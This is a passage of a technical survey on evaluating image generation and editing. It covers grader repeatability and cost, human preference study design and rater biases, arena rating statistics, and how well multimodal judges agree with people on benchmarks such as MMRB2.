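Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 50% chance of giving a mark of 7, a 40% chance of giving 8 and a 10% chance of giving 6. At 0.5, the probabilities become 60%, 38% and 2%. At 0, the model always chooses 7. *RS-RIE-Bench* uses a temperature of 0 for this reason. This removes most of the variation between runs, but a small change in the prompt could still change the mark to 8, which was nearly as likely as 7. Even at 0, a hosted model can give different replies to the same request, because its calculations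 may depend slightly on what else the server is processing.

Gui and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same edits three times with the same settings. Each edit got five marks from 0 to 5, for a total of up to 25. The averages were:

| Editor and images | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana, synthetic images | 16.56 | 16.46 | 16.54 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, synthetic images | 16.64 | 16.48 | 16.58 |
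| Nano Banana, real images | 18.04 | 18.19 | 18.22 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, real images | 18.38 | 18.71 | 18.70 |

The paper reports that differences rarely exceeded 0.3 percentage points, but these are actually points on the 25-point scale. The largest difference, 0.33, is 1.3% of that scale. Although the differences are small, some rankings are still unreliable. On synthetic images, the two editors were never more than 0.08 points apart, while Qwen-Image-Edit's average varied by up to 0.16 points between runs.

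Stable averages also don't show that the scores of individual images are stable. If one edit's score rises from 15 to 20 and another's falls from 20 to 15, the average stays the same. If the total for each of the roughly 690 synthetic images varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average would have a standard deviation of only 2/√690, or about 0.08. Gui and colleagues' averages varied by about that much, so their result is compatible with substantial changes in individual scores. To measure those changes, they would have to compare the three totals for each image.

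Repeatability also doesn't show that the scores are right. A grader that gave every edit a 15 would be perfectly repeatable. If GPT-4o misses a particular kind of fault, it will probably miss it in all three runs.

Grading the same image several times and averaging the marks reduces random variation and produces finer scores. With the probabilities above, the average approaches 7.3 instead of jumping between 6, 7 and 8. Jiang and colleagues averaged four runs of EditScore, a model trained to score edits. Four runs take four times as much computation, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all of them share.

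Finer scores are useful because whole-number marks allow few possible results. *VIEScore*'s overall score has only 43 possible values because it is based on the product of two whole numbers from 0 to 10. Models also tend to use some marks much more than others. When several good candidates all get 9 and 9, their overall scores are tied. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* adds three ratings for a total from 3 to 30, which allows more distinct values, although the three ratings may rise and fall together.

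### Cost compared with CLIP

Grading 1,000 edits with *VIEScore* and GPT-4o would cost roughly $9 at OpenAI's 2025 list prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. For an edit with images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, *VIEScore*'s two requests contain three images in total, or 2,295 tokens, plus perhaps 550 tokens of text. The two replies might add 150 tokens. If a newer model wrote 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning for each request at the same output price, this would add $20 per thousand edits.

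At the speed Hessel and colleagues measured, CLIPScore takes 15 seconds to score a thousand images on one consumer graphics card. Renting such a card for 15 seconds costs less than a cent, so GPT-4o costs roughly a thousand times as much or more. The difference in cost hardly matters for a benchmark of 606 edits. OpenAI's models cost about $500 for all the experiments in *VIEScore*.

Wei and colleagues had millions of edits to filter for training data, which would cost about $9,000 per million with GPT-4o at the rate above. They instead had GPT-4o grade 50,000 examples for each of seven kinds of edit, then trained InternVL2, an open model with eight billion parameters, to imitate its scores and explanations. In one example, an edit meant to turn rugby players into astronauts only gave them padded suits. Before this training, InternVL2 gave the edit 10 for success and 10 for over-editing.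 Afterward, it gave 5 and 6, and its explanation included the players' overly long limbs. A grader trained this way is cheap to run but likely to learn GPT-4o's mistakes.

### Changing versions and the graders of 2026

OpenAI has released several dated versions of GPT-4o, including GPT-4o-2024-11-20, along with an undated name that it can redirect to a newer version. A program that uses the undated name may get different scores from one month to the next without any change to its own code. OpenAI can also withdraw a version, after which nobody can repeat the original grading.

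GPT-4o was still in use as a grader in March 2026. Jiang and colleagues label their grader "GPT-4o (26-03-24)", which appears to be the date of use rather than the version. Anyone who wants to repeat an older GPT-4o result first has to check whether OpenAI still offers the same version.

Other benchmarks of 2026 mostly use newer or open models:

| Benchmark | Grader | Format |
|---|---|---|
| GEditBench v2 | GPT-4o for following instructions and visual quality; PVC-Judge for preservation | Choice between two edits |
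| MultiEditBench | GPT-4.1 | Marks from 0 to 10 |
| *RS-RIE-Bench* | GPT-5.1, with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen-3.5 for comparison | Three marks from 1 to 5 |

PVC-Judge is an open model that Jiang and colleagues trained only for this purpose, partly because closed models can change. A team can keep a copy of an open model and run the same version years later. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) repeats its GPT-4V grading with the open model Qwen3VL-8B, using the same images, prompts and rules, to test whether the results depend on the grader.

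In Liu and colleagues' tests on all of GEdit-Bench's English requests, InstructPix2Pix scored 3.2 with the GPT grader and 4.6 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The gap was much smaller for the best editor, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 7.5 and 7.7. The two graders ranked the eight editors in the same order, except that Step1X-Edit and Gemini swapped third and fourth place. However, a new editor graded by Qwen could appear to beat an old one graded by GPT just because Qwen gives higher marks. A team that changes graders therefore has to regrade its old images before comparing them with new ones.

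## How human preference studies are run, and what biases them

Researchers validate automated judges against human judgments, which depend on the question asked, the raters and the prompts. Two careful studies of the same generators can therefore rank them differently.

### Ways to ask the question

Suppose a prompt asks for a cartoon cat, dressed as a professor, that is writing a book, and also gives the book's title. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, use such a prompt to illustrate four ways of asking people about prompt alignment:

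- On a rating scale, often called a Likert scale, people give each image a mark from 1 to 5.
- In word-level marking, they mark the words that the image fails to show, such as "cartoon" if the cat looks real.
- On a checklist, they answer a question about each element, such as "Is the cat writing a book?"
- In a side-by-side comparison, they see images from two generators and choose the better match, or say that they are unsure.

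A rating scale needs only one answer per image, but each rater has to decide how many points to deduct for a misspelled title. Word-level marking and checklists leave less to the rater's discretion and show what is wrong, but they require more answers per image. Checklist scores also depend on the questions. For the prompt "a bridge with no cars on it", a language model wrote a question asking whether there were cars. Raters using the checklist gave the images from three of the four generators only 0.5 out of 1, although the same images got full marks with word-level marking and the rating scale.

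Side-by-side comparisons are usually easier for raters. However, a win may only mean that the other image was worse, and results from different years are hard to compare if the opponents have changed. Public arenas use this format with prompts that visitors type themselves. *K-Sort Arena* instead has voters rank several images at once, so a ranking of four images gives six pairwise comparisons. Combined with a method for choosing informative match-ups, this made its rankings stabilize 16.3 times faster than with the Elo system.

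### What papers reported, and a proposed standard

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them from computer vision conferences held between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen had no human evaluation at all. The other 20 often omitted basic details:

| Detail | Papers that reported it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Instructions to raters | 5 |
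| Number of ratings per sample | 4 |
| Payment | 3 |
| Qualifications required of raters | 2 |
| Agreement between raters | 0 |

If a paper doesn't report how much its raters agreed, readers cannot tell whether the raters judged the images similarly or answered almost at random. Many papers also used fewer than 100 samples per generator.

Otani and colleagues proposed a standard protocol for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Workers see one image with its caption and rate on five-point scales how well the image matches the caption and whether it looks real or AI-generated. Three workers rate each image. The team chose ratings over comparisons because comparisons would require all studies to share a baseline generator, which would soon be out of date. They also wrote a reporting template that covers every detail in the table, and they released their interface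 and individual ratings.

The protocol is fairly cheap. Workers earned $0.05 per image, or $10 an hour at the median pace of 18 seconds per image. The team's comparison of four generators with real photographs took 15,000 ratings and 30 hours, and cost about $750 before the site's fees.

The paper gives two minimums for the number of prompts. It recommends more than 500 in one place, but elsewhere finds that more than 100 are enough to rank these four generators consistently. The generators' average ratings were far apart, so a study of closely matched generators would need more. The number of ratings per image also matters. For each of 13 captions, the team collected 60 ratings of the photograph and 60 of a Stable Diffusion image. When they randomly drew only a few of those ratings, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than the photographs on alignment. The test was hard because the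 team had chosen captions on which earlier raters disagreed.

Agreement was also lower on difficult prompts. Krippendorff's α was 0.48 for alignment and 0.41 for realism on COCO's everyday captions, but 0.19 and 0.13 on DrawBench, which includes long prompts, rare words and misspellings.

### The same images under four questionnaires

Wiles and colleagues tested how much the questionnaire affects the results. They collected about 108,000 annotations by having people use all four formats to judge images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL, and Google's Muse and Imagen. Half of the 2,000 prompts came from existing datasets. The rest, many written by a language model, targeted particular skills, such as counting or rendering text.

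On the prompts from existing datasets, the format decided whether Imagen or Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out ahead:

| Format | Imagen, average from 0 to 1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, average from 0 to 1 | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level marking | 0.74 | 0.86 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Rating scale | 0.60 | 0.67 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Checklist | 0.84 | 0.76 | Imagen |
| Side by side | | | Imagen |

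On the skill prompts, Imagen won in all four formats. Which model came first also depended on the choice of prompts. SDXL had the highest averages on the existing prompts, although its lead over Muse was mostly not statistically significant, and Muse had the highest averages on the skill prompts.

The rating-scale result in the table is the least reliable, because raters of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images reached an α of only 0.36. Otherwise α ranged from 0.56 to 0.78 for rating scales, from 0.57 to 0.75 for checklists and from 0.66 to 0.82 for word-level marking. Side-by-side choices were less consistent, with an α below 0.5 in six of 12 comparisons. Two images can match a prompt about equally well, which makes the choice between them arbitrary, so raters can disagree even if comparisons are easier. The other three formats predicted the side-by-side winner for only about 70% of pairs.

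Some of the disagreement came from the prompts. Raters who don't know the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru cannot easily judge images for "a bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", and people differ on what counts as "a futuristic sculpture". Wiles and colleagues picked out 1,256 prompts on which raters mostly agreed. On the skill prompts among them, all four formats gave the same ranking of generators. But a study limited to such prompts leaves out some of the hard cases that people care about.

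The format also changes which automated judge looks best. These are results on the prompts from existing datasets:

| Automated judge | Spearman correlation with the rating scale | Accuracy on side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 41.7% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| VQAScore | 0.54 | 73.1% |
| Gecko metric | 0.58 | 72.2% |

TIFA and DSG track the ratings better than CLIP but pick the winner of a pair less often, probably in large part because they give tied scores far more often. Wiles and colleagues' Gecko metric generates a question for each key word in the prompt, discards questions that don't follow from the prompt, and uses the vision model's probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers. In this test, the Gecko metric and VQAScore had an advantage because they used a newer model, Gemini Flash. With the same older models as TIFA and DSG, the Gecko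 metric still reached a correlation of 0.55 with the ratings and picked the winner in 62.1% of pairs.

### Turning votes into a ranking

Arenas convert side-by-side votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, as Jiang and colleagues did with automated judges' choices between edits. On the Elo scale, its formula for generators A and B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

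A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 10 gives 51%.

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable by maximising the sum of log P(winner beats loser) over all votes. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes and B beats C in 64 of 100. Ratings of 200, 100 and 0 fit these votes, and they predict that A would beat C 76% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. Because all the votes are fitted together, their order doesn't affect the ratings, unlike in chess, where ratings change after every game.

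The prediction for A and C assumes that one number can describe how good each generator is. If A is best at logos, B at portraits and C at cartoons, voters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of ratings can represent that. One entry can also rank above another overall without clearly beating it in direct votes. In a comparison by the image company Everypixel, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, but *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports no statistically clear advantage when raters compared the two directly.

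Only differences between ratings matter, so each site picks its own reference point. The *Text to Image Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives the generator FLUX.2 [dev] exactly 1,000 with no margin of error. Two equally good generators may be rated 1,195 there and 1,422 on another site.

Small leads take many votes to confirm. The 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n) for n votes. With 2,401 votes, the margin is two percentage points, so an observed win rate of 52% is just significantly different from 50%. But if the true rate is 52%, which corresponds to a lead of only 14 Elo points, a study of that size will detect the lead only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 4,900 votes, not counting ties. If the true rate is 55%, about 780 votes are enough for the same chance.

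### The main arenas in 2026

On the voting site Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see the results of two unnamed models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after each vote, and the ranking includes only votes cast before the names appear.

| Leaderboard | Date in 2026 | Votes | Models | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, image generation | 3 June | 5,367,560 | 66 | 1,384 |
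| Arena, image editing | 16 November | 32,025,912 | 64 | 1,519 |
| Arena, generation of art only | 29 November | 953,510 | 88 | 1,422 |
| Artificial Analysis, image generation | September | 1,868 to 21,500 per model | 165 | 1,195 |

OpenAI led all four. In Arena (2026)'s editing ranking, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst was 35 points ahead of the next model, a predicted win rate of 55% in direct comparisons. In the art category, the same model led GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst by four points, a predicted win rate of 50.6%. Confirming a lead that small from direct comparisons would take about 59,000 votes. Arena therefore also publishes the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold. On its June leaderboard, the generator in 18th place could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 16th to 24th.

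A large vote total can be spread unevenly across models. In March, one Google model had appeared in 10.6 million of the 24.8 million editing votes Arena had counted, while an xAI model had appeared in 28,700.

Leads can also change quickly. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 led in image generation by more than 240 points in April, which implies that it won about 80% of comparisons with its nearest rival. By 3 June, the OpenAI model in first place led by 104 points, which implies a win rate of about 65%. Stronger rivals and a growing number of votes could both have contributed.

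In June, Artificial Analysis based its ranking on blind votes by users of its public arena, but its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* now describes the voters as "validated private evaluators". HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 fell from third in June to 28th in September. New releases explain only part of that drop, because 13 of the 27 models above it in September came out before June, and only two of those had outranked it then. The new voters may have different tastes, but new prompts could also explain the rest of the drop.

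### What distorts the answers, and what helps

Raters may judge that an attractive image matches the prompt when it doesn't. When Artificial Analysis launched its public arena in 2024, it asked visitors which image "best represents the prompt", but a visitor who thinks both do will presumably choose the prettier one. The evidence for this bias is mostly indirect. For example, PickScore sometimes scores a prettier image above a more faithful one.

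Asking about alignment and realism separately helps raters distinguish them. Otani and colleagues told workers to judge alignment only by content and showed them an image with irregular textures that still matched its caption exactly. The workers did distinguish the two qualities. Among the three weaker generators, they ranked LAFITE first for alignment and last for realism, and GLIDE last for alignment and first for realism. Realism could still bias alignment ratings to a smaller degree. To measure this, researchers could show raters polished and flawed versions of the same content and compare the alignment ratings.

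Raters agree less when the criteria are vague. In a pilot with 200 images, Otani and colleagues compared generic answer labels with specific ones, such as "has a few minor discrepancies". They also replaced a general question about quality with one about whether the image looked real or AI-generated. With the more specific wording, agreement (α) rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment and from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism.

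Hurried workers do more than add noise. The same team repeated the pilot with differently qualified workers:

| Requirement | Median seconds per image | α, realism | α, alignment | Realism of Stable Diffusion's images | Realism of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good record on the site | 12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Good record, English-speaking country | 16 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
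| The same, plus a short test | 20 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| "Master" status awarded by the site | 25 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The fastest group rated photographs only 0.97 points above Stable Diffusion's images, while the "masters" rated them 1.93 points above. Inattention made the generated images seem much closer in quality to photographs. A good record (more than 5,000 completed tasks, with at least 99% approved) did not prevent this. Otani and colleagues chose "masters", though Amazon doesn't make clear how it awards that status, and limited each worker to 250 images.

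Arenas can also check whether voters are paying attention. BudgetPixel, a commercial image site with a small arena, includes calibration pairs that test voters and don't count toward the ratings. It also sets a minimum viewing time, limits voters to 30 votes a day, and gives half weight to votes from visitors who haven't signed in. Such checks catch careless voters, but they don't catch people who vote carefully and have unusual tastes.

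A narrow pool of raters limits whom the results represent. The location requirement in the table improved agreement, but it admitted workers from only five countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Their ratings cannot show whether people in India or Japan would prefer the same images. The Irn-Bru prompt shows that raters can lack the local knowledge needed to judge an image. Differences in taste between cultures are harder to measure from past studies, since many did not even report how many people took part. Researchers can reveal such differences by recruiting in several countries and publishing each rating with the rater's country and language.

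Experts notice faults that matter in professional work, but they are another narrow pool. Everypixel's comparison relied on 13 production professionals, and the company also sells image generation. Rebules observes that raters stop agreeing on which image is better once generators become good, because obvious faults like broken anatomy and garbled text become rarer. Expert panels are most useful for tasks with professional standards, such as product photography, and less useful for predicting what the public will like.

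Arena's voters are volunteers who choose their own prompts. Arena analysed more than four million prompts and found that about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% for 3D work. An overall ranking reflects this mix. Suppose generator A wins 70% of votes on logos and 40% on portraits. With equal numbers of each, it wins 55% overall, but if 80% of the prompts are portraits, it wins only 46%. To address this, Arena publishes separate rankings for seven categories. In January 2026, Qwen-image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits.

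About 15% of the prompts gave voters no sensible basis for a choice. Some visitors had asked for a résumé or a video, or wanted to edit a picture they hadn't uploaded. Arena used a language model to remove these prompts. Strong generators then gained points and weak ones lost them, as one would expect if votes on meaningless prompts are nearly random.

Arena's commercial ties create another possible bias. It sells evaluations to AI companies and lets them test unreleased models under codenames. When a company releases one of the tested versions, Arena publishes that version's score. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, whose scores each have a margin of error of ±11 points, and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about nine points too high until enough new votes correct it. Publishing the number of versions tested would let readers allow for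 this.

Repeated votes by the same people make rankings look more certain than they are. Artificial Analysis warns that its margins of error may be slightly too narrow because they treat every vote as independent. If each evaluator cast 100 votes and those votes had a correlation of 0.01, the true margins would be about 1.4 times as wide as reported.

Majority votes can hide disagreement. If 60% of people prefer image A, the majority of five random raters will favour A 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 will favour it 85% of the time. Adding raters makes the vote more likely to pick the more popular image, but the verdict "A is better" doesn't show that 40% of people prefer B. Averages can hide a split too. When Otani and colleagues had 60 people rate images, the ratings for some images had several separate peaks, so the mean fell between groups with different opinions. Publishing all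 the ratings lets others see the split and test an automated judge against the share of people who prefer each image.

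## Agreement with people on generated images

Papers that propose a judge usually test it on their own images with their own raters, so 70% accuracy in one paper may be no better than 60% in another. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing CLIPScore, preference-trained scores, VQAScore and multimodal graders on the same human choices.

### One set of pairs for every judge

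The text-to-image part of the benchmark (MMRB2) has 1,000 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, taken from one of five existing benchmarks. The generators range from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

Hu and colleagues used two filters to choose the pairs. For the model filter, nine multimodal models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the images in each pair twice, once in each order, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The team dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or 18) agreed.

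For the human filter, three professional annotators compared the images in each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which generators had made them. The team dropped a pair if the annotators' ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was too close to the middle of the scale, or if the majority verdict was a tie. They kept about half of the rated pairs.

Each multimodal grader then judged every remaining pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately, so a grader that always picked the first image would score exactly 50%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that a judge scoring one image at a time cannot have this position bias.

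| Judge | Accuracy on MMRB2's generated images |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| Agreement among the annotators | 95.3% |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so CLIPScore's result is indistinguishable from chance. GPT-4o did no better than HPSv3, a much cheaper judge, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were ten points ahead of both. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest models. GPT-4o did somewhat better on edited images, at 65.0%.

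Results also depend on how a model is used. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 50.4% when asked to choose between the images. VQAScore, which used the same model to score each image separately, reached 58.3%.

### What the filters do to the figures

The model filter makes accuracy lower than it would be on ordinary pairs. Suppose nearly all nine models agree on 400 of 1,000 pairs, and the filter removes those 400. If a grader is right on 95% of the removed pairs and 65% of the other 600, its accuracy is 77% before the filter and 65% after it.

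Because this filter came before the human ratings, it also removed pairs for which nearly all the models chose the wrong image. MMRB2 therefore can't reveal mistakes that nearly all nine models share.

The model filter probably lowers the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 more than those of judges that were not part of it. If GPT-4o picks the wrong image in both orders while the other eight models in the filter pick the right one, only 16 of the 18 verdicts agree, so the pair stays in and GPT-4o's mistake counts. But if all nine models are right and only Gemini 3 Pro would be wrong, the pair is dropped and Gemini 3 Pro's mistake never counts. The same is true of mistakes by CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv3 on dropped pairs. The filter also keeps pairs on which GPT-4o alone is right, but these should be rarer. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's four-point lead over GPT-5 may therefore come from the filter. Hu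 and colleagues argue that the variety of models and the high threshold limit such bias.

The human filter has the opposite effect, because judges do better on pairs with a clear winner. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect on GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 pairs. Three experts relabelled the pairs, and a second version of the set kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. PickScore's accuracy rose from 70.0% on the full set to 79.2% on the filtered one.

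The human filter also inflates the annotators' 95.3% agreement, because Hu and colleagues calculated it after removing the disputed pairs. People can agree much less on ordinary pairs. In the HPSv2 study, their agreement on similar generators was 65.2%. MMRB2 consists of pairs on which people mostly agree and models don't, so the gap between people and models looks especially large.

### Two images from the same generator

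About 57% of the pairs contain two images from the same generator. All five of the most accurate graders did worse on these than on pairs from different generators:

| Grader | Different generators | Same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.0% | 59.1% |

Two images from one generator tend to have the same style and similar faults, so the grader has to detect smaller differences. The lower figures apply when someone generates several candidates and has a grader pick the best.

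Hu and colleagues also tested whether a grader can help by choosing among several images. Generators made eight images per prompt, and the grader chose one through a knockout tournament. With GPT-5 choosing, the generator FLUX's score on a set of compositional prompts rose from 73% to 79%. (This set shares the name GenAI-Bench with the pairs above but is unrelated to them.) If GPT-5 were right 66.8% of the time in each of the three rounds, the best image would win about 30% of tournaments, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. A grader can therefore be useful for choosing images even though it often misses the best one.

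Across seven graders, accuracy on MMRB2 had a correlation above 0.8 with the quality of the images the graders chose. This supports using MMRB2 to choose a grader, but seven is a small sample, and a correlation of exactly 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. The benchmarks' own metrics measured the improvement in image quality, so the result doesn't directly show that people would prefer the chosen images.

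Repeating a model's grading and taking the majority verdict does little to improve its agreement with people. When Hu and colleagues used nine verdicts, agreement rose by about one percentage point on average across MMRB2's tasks for the GPT and Gemini models, and did not rise for the Qwen3-VL models. Most of the models' mistakes evidently recur when the grading is repeated.

### Graders released in 2026

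Kan and colleagues tested newer models on the same MMRB2 pairs and on both versions of GenAI-Bench:

| Judge | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
| RubricRM-9B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7% | 66.2% | 77.0% |
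| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on MMRB2 than Gemini 3 Pro had. GPT-5.4 scored three points lower in Kan and colleagues' test than GPT-5 had in Hu and colleagues', but differences between the two teams' prompts may explain the gap. Both teams tested Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 62.0% in Hu and colleagues' test and 66.6% in Kan and colleagues'. Open models improved most clearly, with the best result rising from 64.1% to 72.7%.

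PickScore and HPSv3 beat GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 on GenAI-Bench but lose to all three on MMRB2. The age of the images is a likely reason. GenAI-Bench dates from 2024, and Hu and colleagues suggest that preference-trained scores do worse on recent images because they were trained on images from older generators. A team scoring images from a current generator should therefore give more weight to the MMRB2 column.

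RubricRM, Kan and colleagues' grader, first writes criteria specific to the prompt and weights each one. It then scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion and picks the image with the higher weighted total. To create the training data, the team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the human choice for each pair and had it write criteria and scores consistent with that choice. Training on about 32,000 pairs raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3.5 model on MMRB2 from about 67% to 72%.

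Graders also do much better when they compare two images than when they score each one separately. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash both ways on MMRB2. It picked the right image in 70.8% of pairs when it compared the two, but gave the right image the higher score in only 36.6% when it scored them separately. Most of this gap came from ties. Counting each tie as half a point raises the second figure to 62.1%, which implies that about half the pairs tied. When the scores differed, the right image had the higher score about 75% of the time.

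Kao and colleagues then used 256 human choices to derive a list of weighted rules. Each rule's contribution to an image's score was its weight multiplied by Gemini 3 Flash's probability of "yes". This raised the model's accuracy with separate scores to 71.4%. The fair comparison is with 62.1%, the accuracy of the earlier scores with ties broken at random, because probabilities rarely tie.

Some researchers already use newer graders than the ones in these tests. *Draw and Tell* (2026), for example, bases its main preference results on blind comparisons by Claude Opus 5.5. MMRB2 may also be easier than real use, since *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the benchmark's prompts as generally simpler than those of real users.

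### Do models "align well with humans"?

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, reached a more favourable verdict on older graders. They had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 open generators. For each pair, one person gave an overall verdict on a five-level scale and separate verdicts on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and object adherence, meaning whether the requested objects are present. The agreement with people's overall verdicts was:

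| Judge | Cohen's κ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.176 | 0.461 |
| PickScore | 0.164 | 0.498 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.140 | 0.407 |
| HPSv2 | 0.133 | 0.398 |
| ImageReward | 0.128 | 0.398 |
| VQAScore | 0.110 | 0.356 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.071 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.063 | 0.286 |
| Pixtral | 0.045 | 0.140 |

GPT-4o has a small lead on κ, and PickScore has a small lead on correlation. Unlike Pearson's r, unweighted κ treats every mismatch as a full disagreement, even when one rating is "slightly better" and the other is "much better" for the same image.

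The κ values don't support the paper's conclusion that language models and preference-trained scores "align well with humans" as overall judges. If chance agreement were 25%, GPT-4o's κ would mean that it gave the same verdict as the human rater on only 38% of pairs. Parthasarathy and colleagues also compared some of the researchers' ratings with those of college students and found a κ between 0.34 and 0.70, depending on the quality judged, and correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. GPT-4o's κ is about half the lowest κ between these two groups.

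Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.75, the upper limit for a judge's correlation with a person is √0.75, or about 0.87, and the best automated judge reached 0.498. It would have been fairer to describe that judge as "moderately" aligned with people.

### Aesthetics, anatomy and missing objects

Parthasarathy and colleagues also measured how strongly the verdict on each quality correlated with the overall verdict. For people, aesthetics correlated strongly and object adherence only weakly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, object adherence correlated strongly too. GPT-4o's overall verdicts also correlated with aesthetics, but its verdicts on the six separate qualities were nearly unrelated to each other, unlike people's.

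The paper takes this as evidence that models don't reason about images as people do, but there are other possible explanations. People who like an image may rate it higher on every quality, which would make their separate verdicts correlate even if they didn't weigh each quality carefully. In that case, GPT-4o's weaker correlations could be an advantage for anyone who wants separate scores. People may also have seemed indifferent to missing objects because usually neither image was missing any, so missing objects could hardly affect the overall verdict.

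The team made large sets of synthetic images to test four qualities in isolation. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D model of the human body with its joints in possible or impossible positions. For composition, they placed one household object above, below, left or right of another.

| Judge | Anatomy | Composition | Style | Aesthetics (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% | 0.671 |
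| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% | 0.583 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% | 0.257 |
| Best model trained for the task | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% | 0.847 |

On anatomy, GPT-4o and Claude did barely better than guessing, which would score 50%. They often rejected normal bodies in motion, such as someone running or kicking a ball. Asking the models to estimate joint angles first didn't help. The estimates were reasonable, but GPT-4o was then right only 46% of the time. Training improved composition and style far more than anatomy. The aesthetics column is weaker evidence about human taste, because the reference ratings came from another model, AesExpert.

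Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *MJ-Bench*, also found that the best judge depends on the quality being judged. GPT-4o had the best average across their six categories. Small scoring models based on CLIP did better than open multimodal models on prompt alignment and image quality. The multimodal models did better on safety and on detecting social bias, which the researchers attribute to stronger reasoning. They also found that multimodal graders were more accurate and stable when the grading scale used words instead of numbers.

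Newer open models now agree with people about recent images more often than small scoring models do, at least on overall preference. On MMRB2, Qwen3-VL-32B beat PickScore by more than five points.

### Why Gemini and people disagree about a requirement

Agreement looks much higher when the judge checks whether an image meets one stated requirement. Wang and colleagues checked 1,200 cases and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority of five annotators 86% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the majority of the other four 94.8% of the time.

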